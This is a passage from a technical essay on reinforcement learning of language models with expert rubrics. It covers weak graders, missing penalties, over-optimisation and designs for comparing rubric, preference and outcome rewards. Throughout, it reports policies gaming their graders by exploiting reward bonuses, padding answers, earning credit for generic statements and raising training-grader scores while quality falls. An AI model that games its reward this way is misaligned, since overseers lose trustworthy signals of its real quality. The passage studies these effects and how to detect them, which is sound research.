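A rising share of false credits doesn't necessarily mean that the grader makes more mistakes. Suppose 61 of 100 new credits are sound and 39 are false. If 21 are sound and 39 are false later, the false share rises from 39% to 65% because real improvements have become rarer. Researchers should therefore report the number of false credits as well as their share.

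The grader also affected the quality of the answers, as measured on HealthBench, which played no part in training. The policy started at 0.214. Under the weak grader it peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper says it lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores give about a fifth.) Under the strong grader it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Both runs used the same rubrics, so the lower plateau under the weak grader wasn't the limit of what the rubric authors knew.

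Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated the grader's effect more cleanly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, added a bonus to the reward for answers that showed a chosen habit, such as self-praise, and tracked the ordinary rubric score separately.

| Training | HealthBench score |
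|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubrics alone | 47.4 |
| Rubrics, with a bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Rubrics, with a bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Rubrics, with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The policy with the self-praise bonus finished 6.7 points below its starting score. Without the rubric-only run for comparison, this drop could be mistaken for a pull-down, even though the physicians' knowledge was the same in every run. Of eight runs across two data sets, the policy began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps in six and never did in the other two. A short run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

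Checking the grader on ordinary answers isn't enough either. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, frontier models' marks for a fixed set of answers fell within the range of cheaper models' marks. GPT-4o-mini also matched medical experts' judgments of ordinary answers nearly as well as the frontier panel, with a macro-F1 of 76.3 compared with 79.7 to 80.9. Yet training a policy against GPT-4o-mini for hundreds of steps exposed many of its weaknesses.

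*MetaRubric* describes a more direct check, a deletion test. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure, and a criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer mentions only that guidelines vary by region, but the grader gives it credit. To see how common this was, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted the content the criterion required and left the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Removing the required content therefore made little difference, though GPT-5.5 may have left traces of it in some answers.

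A lenient grader can also hide a ceiling. If a criterion states the wrong dose but the grader accepts any dose, a policy that gives the right dose loses no reward. The experiment would then show no pull-down, even though strict grading of the same rubric might have caused one.

*MetaRubric* proposes a method that scores each criterion on whether the answer fulfils it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, then counts only the lowest score. The method also clarifies ambiguous criteria without changing what they require, and trains on extra versions of questions with one fact changed. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, it beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points with three models.

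Other versions of the training algorithm achieved most of this gain. The best of them came within 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points of *MetaRubric*, though each result comes from a single run. A plateau under ordinary GRPO can therefore come from the algorithm as well as the grader, and researchers should try a second algorithm before they attribute the plateau to the rubrics.

### Missing penalties

Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it has. In the medical run with the strong grader, the frontier panel compared the trained policy's answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of them. Without it, the same three models preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

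| | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is the rubrics' weighting. About 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something in the answer, and 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or other faults. Nearly half of the total weight was for stating particular facts, while only 3.6% was for being correct throughout. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for including things, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding faults. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

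The mark for factual correctness could have fallen without the policy losing any medical knowledge, because the judges scored answers by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, one of them false, and a later answer makes 30, three of them false. The mark falls from 5 to 3, although 10% of the claims are false in both. The study's analysis suggests something like this happened. As the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, it made more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false was essentially unrelated to how many of these criteria it met (a correlation of −0.008).

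The judges also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This rule is reasonable for medical advice, but it probably contributed to the preference for the base model.

Comparing the two graders gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger grader cut the loss by more than half in both subjects. Missing penalties may explain much of the rest, but the study didn't retrain the policy with penalties added, so the evidence for this is only correlational. The study also ran each configuration once and relied on model judges.

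Researchers can test for missing penalties by asking the same authors to add criteria against padding, irrelevance and false claims, then retraining the policy. Experts can write such criteria when the format allows negative weights, as in *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for law and finance with weights from −10 to 10. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the *PRBench* criteria, but this check didn't cover what the authors had left out, so it can't show whether a rubric has enough penalties.

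### What authors don't know and what they don't write

The medical result isn't evidence about the rubric authors' competence, although it looks like a pull-down because the policy gave worse answers after training on rubrics. Physicians know that padding and false statements are bad, but may not write this down because it seems obvious or because nobody can list every possible mistake. The models that wrote these rubrics included some criteria against medical errors, but gave them little weight. The study also didn't test what the authors knew or separate the questions they could answer from those they couldn't.

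Experts often leave things they know out of their rubrics. According to *ExpertLongBench* (2025), instructors often add private criteria to an assignment's public rubric because it is too general. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) refined rubrics using experts' comments on drafts. A five-item starting rubric for research proposals gained criteria on organisation, wording and how well the proposal draws the literature together. Commenting on a real answer seems to bring out expectations that people don't think to list in advance.

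Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) identified a part of preference that stated criteria couldn't capture by ruling out other explanations. But no domain expert wrote a rubric for the study, so an expert might have been able to write the missing criteria. The paper cautions that this remainder is "not shown to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it".

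Authors may leave a point out of a rubric even though they know it, so a test for a knowledge ceiling must also show that they fail to recognise the better answer, or the missing point, when asked about it directly. Stronger experts first establish which answer is better and why. Researchers then ask the authors about the point without revealing the correction, because an author who sees it may learn from it. In the sodium bicarbonate case, they could ask whether the patient's test results are consistent with one another. After this questioning, the authors see both answers, unlabelled, and choose between them.

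Next, the authors revise their rubric using only what they already know, and a stronger expert revises a second copy. Retraining the policy on each version shows whether the loss came from knowledge the authors lack or only from a criterion they left out.

| Do the authors recognise the better answer? | Result of retraining | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The authors' revision removes the loss | They knew the point but hadn't written it |
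| Yes | Only the stronger expert's revision removes the loss | They can recognise the point but can't turn it into a usable criterion |
| No | Only the stronger expert's revision removes the loss | They didn't know the point |
| Either | Neither revision removes the loss | The cause lies in the grader, the algorithm or the policy |

Only the result in the third row is good evidence that the authors' knowledge was the limit. Even then, both revisions should have the same number of criteria and a similar balance of rewards and penalties. Otherwise, the stronger expert's version may do better because it is better designed.

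### Training too long

A policy can improve for a hundred steps and then mostly learn to raise its grader's scores. In the main training run of Goel and colleagues, a frozen copy of the starting policy graded the research plans. Its scores rose throughout training, but after about step 120 they diverged from those of Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger grader not used in training. Claude rated the plans as increasingly inefficient in cost and effort, while the training grader rated them as increasingly efficient. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the checkpoint from step 100 for their main results.

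A pull-down could also grow during training, so a peak followed by a fall doesn't identify the cause. To identify it, researchers need two curves from a stronger grader, one with the rubric and one without. In a pull-down, the policy actually meets more criteria, so the stronger grader's rubric score should keep rising while experts who ignore the rubric see answers get worse on questions the rubric's authors get wrong. If the stronger grader's rubric score also stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the training grader.

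Frontier graders are expensive to run at every checkpoint, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with}}(o)\right]$$

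where $o$ is one of these answers and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). If $\ell$ is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4, which means that each token is on average about two thirds as probable without the rubric. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. With the weak grader, the training reward didn't indicate this peak. But the gap can't detect a knowledge ceiling, because a policy that learned the authors' mistakes would also come to answer as if it could see the rubric.

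In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the late decline by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria at each training step, so the policy isn't rewarded for the same criteria every time. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers to separate test questions. With ordinary training on medical rubrics, the score from Claude peaked near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers climbed to 72%.

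| Criteria ignored at each step | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but hardly changed the peak. Ignoring criteria at random adds no knowledge to a rubric, so if dropout prevents a fall in quality, the fall probably came from over-optimisation. We can infer little from this about what limited the policy at its peak.

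This inference can fail, because dropout can also weaken a real pull-down. In the earlier example, seven of eight answers accepted a wrong criterion, and the one that objected had an advantage of −2.65. When that criterion drops out, all eight answers get the same reward and the advantage is 0, so dropping it half the time halves the average push against the objection. Researchers who use dropout as a control should check separately whether the policy still adopts planted false criteria.

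The medical gain is also uncertain. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, 50% dropout raised the late score on HealthBench-Hard from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1. The larger gain on ResearchQA is more convincing, although it comes from one run per setting. Ignoring groups of similar criteria beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report. The 2.8-point gain came from the same medical setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

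The strict cap can be tested only on a policy that earns nearly full marks, and over-optimisation also makes it harder to tell when a policy has reached that point. After 600 steps of ordinary training, Qwen3-8B met 87.7% of the positive criteria on the medical test according to GPT-4o-mini, but 48.7% according to Claude, which graded the same answers. A stronger grader therefore has to confirm the policy's score.

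### No more ability to draw out

Because GRPO only reinforces what the policy already produces, a policy that has used up its latent ability will stop improving however much the rubric authors know. Goel and colleagues say their training may be viewed as eliciting latent planning abilities, and that teaching new ones may need better learning algorithms.

One check is to put the rubric in the prompt and see whether the policy can then meet the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, this raised the panel's score for the untrained policy from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. Without the rubric in the prompt, the policy trained with the weak grader never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. The policy could therefore meet many more criteria than it did after training.

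But the policy may have copied facts from the prompt, as in the similar test in *RuACT*. A better prompt would name the topic and leave out the fact, for example "explain how the body clears this drug" instead of "state that the kidneys clear this drug". If the policy then gives the right explanation, it had the knowledge and rarely used it.

Researchers can also sample the untrained policy many times without a hint. If a correct point appears in 1% of its answers, 200 samples have an 87% chance of including it. If the point never appears, the policy may be unable to produce it, so a lack of improvement on it is no evidence of a ceiling. But if the policy reliably answered a question before training and does worse on it afterwards, lack of ability is a poor explanation for the loss.

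### The order of the controls

The cheap controls come first, partly because a failure in the grader makes most of the later results impossible to interpret.

1. Test the grader before training, with deleted content and with false criteria. Include answers from a policy that has already trained against a similar grader.
2. Sample the untrained policy repeatedly, with and without topic hints. Record which questions it can answer and where it leads the authors.
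3. Train at least two copies with different graders and the same rubrics, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Train another copy on the true answers, where they exist, which also shows whether narrow training alone does harm.
4. Have a stronger grader apply the same rubrics at every checkpoint. Use the last checkpoint before its scores separate from the training grader's.
5. Compare that checkpoint with the untrained policy without the rubric, using blinded stronger experts and answers of similar length. Count errors per claim as well as per answer.
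6. Ask the authors to add missing penalties, without giving them new information about the subject, and retrain.
7. For any loss that remains, test whether the authors know the relevant facts. Then compare retraining on their revision with retraining on a stronger expert's.

A loss that remains after the first six steps and occurs mainly on questions the authors get wrong may well be a pull-down. The last step tests whether better-informed criteria remove it.

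Even then, some results remain ambiguous. A lack of improvement on matters the authors don't know fits both readings. If the authors recognise a better answer but can't write a criterion that rewards it, the limit is what they can express, and people would disagree about whether that is part of their competence. An author may also know the right dose but write the wrong one by mistake. The policy then learns the mistake, and its performance falls because of an error in the rubric rather than a gap in the author's knowledge.

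A mistake is hardest to detect when the rubric authors, the stronger grader and the expert reviewers all make it, because only an independent outcome, such as how the patient fared, could reveal it.

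## Comparing rubric training with training on preferences and on outcomes

A model that loses knowledge during rubric training might have lost it under any reward based on the same experts' judgment. If physicians share an outdated belief about a drug, it can affect both the criteria they write and the answers they prefer. To find out whether a ceiling is specific to rubrics, researchers have to train copies of one model on different signals from the same experts.

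The comparison uses one base model, one set of prompts and four policies:

| Policy | What the authors provide | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-trained | A rubric for each prompt | Weighted share of criteria met |
| Preference-trained | Choices between pairs of the base model's answers | Score from a reward model trained on those choices |
| Outcome-trained | Nothing | 1 if the result matches a confirmed outcome, otherwise 0 |
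| Untrained | Nothing | None |

The three trained policies should all use GRPO, so that only the reward differs. Each prompt needs both a checkable result and a part that can't be checked, such as a case with a confirmed diagnosis that also calls for a treatment plan. The trained policies and the untrained one then answer test questions that include both ones the rubric authors can answer and ones they can't. Someone other than the rubric authors has to supply the answer key.

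As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole comparison. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics and preferences as ways to judge quality, reports that researchers have lacked data with both rubrics and pairwise choices from the same experts on the same tasks.

Many recent methods combine rubrics and preferences. Some turn rubrics into preference data, and others derive rubrics from pairs of answers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares pairs of answers using an explicit set of general principles. Combining the two signals may train better models, but in this experiment it would make it impossible to tell which signal caused a result.

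### What to hold equal

Researchers can't hold everything equal at once, and each choice helps one of the signals.

| Held equal | Signal it tends to favour | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Rubrics | Authors spend longer on each prompt |
| Author hours | Preferences | Authors can make many choices in the time it takes to write a rubric |
| Training steps | Rubrics | The cost of grading every criterion goes uncounted |
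| Total compute | Outcomes | A program can check a result almost for free |
| Answer length | Preferences and outcomes | Rubric-trained policies often gain marks by writing more |

Author hours are the most important thing to hold equal when the claim is about the authors' competence. If writing a rubric takes an hour and making a preference choice takes six minutes, authors given the same prompts and the same hours make ten choices for every rubric. Researchers could also report a second comparison with one choice per prompt, to show how much the extra choices help.

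The authors also need the same information when they write rubrics as when they choose between answers. An author who chooses between two answers has read both, while a rubric author may have seen only the question. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write some checklists from the user's request alone and others after reading answers of varying quality. Training on the checklists written after reading answers gave 75.3% on FollowBench, which tests whether a model follows several constraints at once, compared with 72.8% for those written from the request alone. Rubric authors should therefore see the pairs of answers used in the preference task before they write.

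The reward model and the rubric grader should start from the same model, because a stronger one can make either training signal look better. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with graders of different sizes, and the policies scored 25.0 to 27.9% with rubrics and 22.0 to 25.4% without. These ranges overlap, so a policy trained with a good grader and no rubric can do as well as one trained with a poor grader and a rubric.

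It is easy to overlook compute when comparing training methods. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaced an 8-billion-parameter grader with a small classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The switch cut the time to reach the same point in training from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes. Two runs with the same number of steps can therefore differ in training time by about a fifth because of the grader alone.

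Researchers usually measure a policy's distance from the base model as

$$D=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ is the base model and $y$ is an answer that the trained policy gives to the question $x$. The distance is zero if training changed nothing. Giving every run the same penalty for moving away doesn't produce the same distance, because some rewards push harder than others. It's better to save checkpoints throughout training and compare the policies where their measured distances match. Over-optimisation would otherwise hit whichever policy had moved furthest.

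*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the same length penalty to every run with a rubric grader. The penalty started at 4,096 tokens and rose steadily, reducing the reward by up to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. It did not apply to test scores. The runs still differed in other ways. One rival method had 250 training steps in two subjects where the others had 300, a self-distillation method had an output limit of 2,048 tokens, and the fine-tuned comparison used a single model for all four subjects while the others had one model per subject. Different methods need different settings, but these differences would make a small gap between two of the runs hard to interpret.

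### What limits each signal

Rubrics can reward only what the authors write down, whereas preferences can also reward good points that an author recognises without having thought of them. Preferences can also go beyond what any one author reliably recognises, because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of choices, though shared mistakes don't. If the authors prefer the better answer in 55% of pairs on some topic, a reward model can learn which answers are better, but if a shared misconception lowers that figure to 45%, the model learns the misconception.

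How well people recognise a better answer also depends on what they can look up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same annotators choose between answers under three conditions. Their choices raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had a model's notes on what mattered in each task, and by 3.2 points when they could also consult search engines and frontier models. The frontier models probably supplied some of the knowledge, so authors in a matched comparison need the same tools when they choose between answers as when they write rubrics. These gains are in reward model scores, and a better reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

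Outcome training avoids the rubric authors' limits only if the answer key is free of them. If the same physicians write the key, the policy will learn their mistakes from it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out that outcome training also assumes somebody can check the whole task. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but nobody can check how a patient would have fared on a plan that no doctor followed. A policy can also reach the right result through bad reasoning and still get full reward.

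Another problem with outcomes is that hard questions often teach the policy nothing. If a policy has a chance $p$ of getting a question right, the chance that all $G$ sampled answers get the same reward is

$$p^{G}+(1-p)^{G}$$

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has a 10% chance of success on a prompt and generates a group of eight answers to it. In 43% of such groups, every answer gets the same reward, nearly always because all of them fail. With sixteen answers, the figure falls to 19%, but this requires twice as much sampling. In their own experiment on search queries, rewards varied within only 6.5% of groups when answers were scored as right or wrong, compared with 44% when the reward gave partial credit.

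Questions beyond the authors' competence are often hard for the policy too. If outcome training doesn't improve the policy's performance on them, the reward may have provided too little signal for GRPO to learn from.

### Showing the untrained policy the rubric

The experiment needs one more control, in which the untrained policy answers with the rubric in its prompt. This shows how the rubric itself changes the answers, because without training, neither over-optimisation nor a lenient training grader can affect them. If the policy normally gets a dose right but gives the author's wrong dose with the rubric, the rubric contains a mistake that training could pass on. The policy may only be following instructions, though, so this control can't show that it would learn the wrong dose as fact.

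Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, turned this control into a training method. They use two copies of the base model. The student sees only the question, while the teacher sees the question and the rubric and never changes. In each training step, the student writes an answer. At every word, or part of a word, the researchers compare the student's probabilities for what comes next with the teacher's, and adjust the student to reduce the gap:

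$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t}),\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,R,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same.

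In the sodium bicarbonate case, the student might write "I would give" and then assign equal probability to 100 and 150 mEq. The teacher has been given 150 as the answer, so it assigns that figure a much higher probability, and training moves the student towards it. Unlike GRPO, self-distillation can teach a figure that the student would almost never produce, so it should pass on both the author's knowledge and mistakes faster.

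The untrained models scored far higher with the rubric in the prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 33% to 78% on medical rubrics and from 38% to 73% on science rubrics, and three other models showed similar gains. Training by self-distillation added an average of only 8.8 points across the four models on the medical rubrics, about a fifth of the gain from having the rubric in the prompt, and 3.5 points on the science rubrics, about a tenth. These shares are rough, because the untrained Qwen-2.5-7B scored 25.1% on the medical rubrics in the main results, not 33%.

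With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, self-distillation did about as well as GRPO. Averaged over two tests per subject, it gained 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Rezaei and colleagues treat the methods as equal, since most results come from a single run. With a stronger grader, GRPO matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it in science, 39.2% to 35.9%. GRPO is also much more expensive, because five passes with sixteen answers each require 80 grading calls per prompt, or about a million for the medical set.

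The answers differed more than the scores. A model extracted the medical claims from answers to 300 HealthBench questions and judged whether each was true. The last two columns show the number of claims multiplied by the share judged true or false.

| Qwen-2.5-7B at the end of training | Claims per answer | Share false | True claims, roughly | False claims, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.8 | 30.5% | 11 | 5 |
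| GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% | 21 | 17 |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% | 17 | 9 |

GRPO added about ten true claims and twelve false ones per answer, while self-distillation added about six true and four false. The same rubrics can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts, depending on how training uses them. If a policy loses knowledge under both methods, the training grader probably isn't the cause, because self-distillation doesn't use one.

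In self-distillation, the student can't be expected to do better than its teacher, which is the base model given the rubric. But the teacher keeps the base model's knowledge, so this limit can be higher than the author's competence. It falls to the author's level only if the teacher follows the rubric even where its answer would be better without it.

### Rubrics against overall marks

Gunjal and colleagues published the comparison closest to this design. They compared rubric writers and also trained the same base model on other signals, using about 3,500 HealthBench questions. They scored each trained model on the same 1,000 test questions.

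| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark from a model | 23.9% |
| Overall mark from a model that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

An overall mark here is a *Likert* reward, meaning a model rates each answer from 1 to 10. Replacing it with a rubric raised the trained model's score by 8.1 points when there was no reference answer, but by only 4.2 points when there was one. Adding a reference answer to the overall mark raised the score by 7.8 points, so the information used for the reward mattered about as much as whether it was an overall mark or a rubric.

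Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms the method that gives an overall mark using a reference answer. The two methods score 32.0% and 31.7%, but similar runs differ by more than that, so it is better to treat them as tied.

GPT-4o-mini assigned the Likert scores used as rewards, and a model's scores aren't a substitute for human preferences. No physician compared two answers, so the experiment can't show whether training on the physicians' choices would have improved the policy more than training on their criteria did.

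The test also favours the rubric-trained policies, because it rewards the kind of coverage they trained for. Essential criteria alone gave 34.9% and full rubrics gave 37.2%, as we would expect from a test that gives marks for extra points whether or not they improve the answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the same judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric and the base model when they didn't.

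Agreement between people and a rubric grader can be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the human annotator and GPT-4o agreed on 69 of the 72 pairs in which both had a preference. But a grader that always picked the trained policy would have matched the annotator on at least 67 of them.

A test with known answers is fairer. On GPQA-Diamond, rubric training scored up to 7% higher than training on an overall mark given without a reference answer. That gain is relative, so if the other policy got 35% right, the rubric-trained one would get 37.5%, or about five more of the 198 questions. The researchers averaged ten runs of the test with the options in a different order each time, which reduces the noise from guessing but not from the small number of questions. The result is modest evidence that rubric training improves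 more than just rubric scores. It isn't evidence for or against the cap, because nobody measured which questions the rubrics' author, o3-mini, could answer.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared rubrics with models trained on preferences as ways to judge answers. They sampled two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of a large number of real user requests. Each evaluator picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen on its picks. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely without using a reward during training.

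One evaluator was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a checklist for each request, helped by small programs for items that code can check, such as whether a word appears. Another was the same model without a checklist. The other two, Skywork and ArmoRM, were existing reward models.

| Evaluator | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
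| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B model, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B model with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

(The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.) Checklists were the only signal that improved the policy on all five tests in the study, including one not shown here. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the checklist and its programs. The checklist did better on every test.

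The study's comparison with reward models is more mixed than its title suggests. Checklists came first on InFoBench and FollowBench, which measure whether an answer meets the requirements in a request. That is close to what a checklist rewards. The Skywork reward model came first on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers, a task close to what a reward model learns. Chen and colleagues cite the study to support a claim that checklists consistently outperform such reward models, but Skywork's 4.4-point lead on AlpacaEval contradicts that claim.

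The reward models also came from other developers, who had trained them on different data. A matched test would need a reward model trained on the preferences of whoever wrote the checklists. A model ten times the size of the policy wrote them, so the study provides little evidence about a policy that is more capable than its checklist writer.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that Skywork and ArmoRM were much better than checklists at predicting which of two answers people prefer, yet were often worse for training. Researchers therefore can't replace the training runs with a measure of how often each signal picks the better answer.

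### Mixing rubrics with outcomes

Two papers from 2026 added rubric criteria to a reward based on a checked result. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter model on questions about images, once with a reward for the final answer alone and once with rubrics that also covered intermediate steps. Programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the grader, and the grader judged the rest.

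The starting model averaged 73.5 on 15 tests. Outcome training raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on which of three question sets the researchers used, and the rubrics raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. These tests mostly have known answers, so they don't favour the rubrics. The gain was smallest, at 0.8 points, on the DeepVision set, which includes visual puzzles. (The paper describes the margin as smaller on another set, OpenMMR, but its scores show the largest gain there, 1.7 points.)

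The result is less certain because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same 15 tests, which inflates both scores and could inflate one more than the other. Several frontier models also wrote the rubrics, so the policy may have benefited from their knowledge. The paper warns that rubric quality can become a bottleneck when the generator leaves out important steps.

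Bansal and colleagues used much less expert time. Their policy rewrites users' questions as search queries, and specialists graded about 100 of its attempts, explaining what made each one good or bad. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria and used them for every question. The reward combines these with a checked result:

$$R=a\,R_{\text{retrieval}}+(1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

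where $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ depends mainly on how high the search ranks passages that contain the answer, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the score on the four criteria and $a$ sets the balance. With the same policy, optimiser and training budget, this reward improved search results by up to 6 or 7%, depending on the measure, compared with right-or-wrong rewards. But it also gives partial credit for the checked result, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts' criteria contributed.

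A matched experiment could use the data collection method of Bansal and colleagues, whose specialists marked each attempt and then explained the mark. If rubric authors chose the better answer in each pair and explained the choice, one session would produce both preference data and material for rubrics, and the two training signals would draw on the same knowledge.

### The decisive analysis

Suppose researchers have run the full comparison with 200 test questions of each kind. Each policy answers every question 20 times, and its score is the percentage of correct answers. These are invented results:

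| | Questions the authors can answer | Questions beyond the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric training | 72 | 48 |
| Preference training | 66 | 54 |
| Rubric minus preference | +6 | −6 |

The *difference of differences* is the second gap minus the first:

$$(48-54)-(72-66)=-12$$

A general advantage of one method, such as a better grader or more compute, should affect both columns and largely cancel out. The remaining number is the change in rubric training's performance, relative to preference training, when the questions go beyond the authors' knowledge. It should be negative if there is a ceiling specific to rubrics, and near zero if the necessary-condition reading is right, because then the criteria don't limit the policy on either kind of question.

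To see whether −12 could be chance, the researchers subtract one policy's score from the other's on each question. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{200}+\frac{30^2}{200}}=3$$

The result is four standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from about −18 to −6. A result near zero would be harder to interpret, because an interval of the same width would still allow a ceiling effect of almost 6 points. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 770 questions of each kind.

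The standard error accounts only for the choice of questions, but training the same policy again with a different random seed will also change the scores somewhat. Suppose each method's gap between the two kinds of question has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. With one run per method, the standard error rises from 3 to 5.2, which puts −12 at 2.3 standard errors from zero. Three runs per method would reduce the standard error to 3.9.

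Even a reliable −12 doesn't show that rubrics made the policy worse. That depends on what the untrained policy scored on the questions beyond the authors:

| Untrained policy's score | Change with rubrics | Change with preferences | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | −8 | −2 | A pull-down, and a larger one with rubrics |
| 48 | 0 | +6 | No gain from rubrics, while preferences taught something |
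| 42 | +6 | +12 | Both helped, so rubrics were only the weaker signal |

The middle row is compatible with the necessary-condition reading, because the authors may have recognised good points that they hadn't written down. Training on their choices would then reward points that their rubrics left out. The prediction of zero therefore holds only for questions where the authors' choices add no useful information to their rubrics. Researchers can find such questions by running the choosing test and keeping those on which the authors do no better than chance. If a model trained on the rubrics still does worse on these questions than one trained on the authors' choices, and worse than the untrained policy, the criteria are probably lowering its performance.

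A difference of differences near zero can also be misleading, because the two policies will lose about the same amount if the authors share a false belief that affects both their criteria and their choices. Comparison with the untrained policy would reveal the loss, and comparison with the outcome-trained policy would help show whether training on these prompts had to cause it.

### Could harder questions explain the pattern?

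Questions beyond the rubric authors' competence are usually harder for everyone. Rubric training might help most on questions the policy can already nearly answer, regardless of who wrote the rubrics, while the benefit of preference training might shrink less as questions get harder. That would produce a negative difference of differences even if the authors' competence imposed no ceiling.

One check is to compare questions of equal difficulty. Suppose the untrained policy scores about 50 on the questions beyond the authors, and 80 of the questions the authors can answer are just as hard for it. The researchers repeat the analysis with those 80 in place of the original 200:

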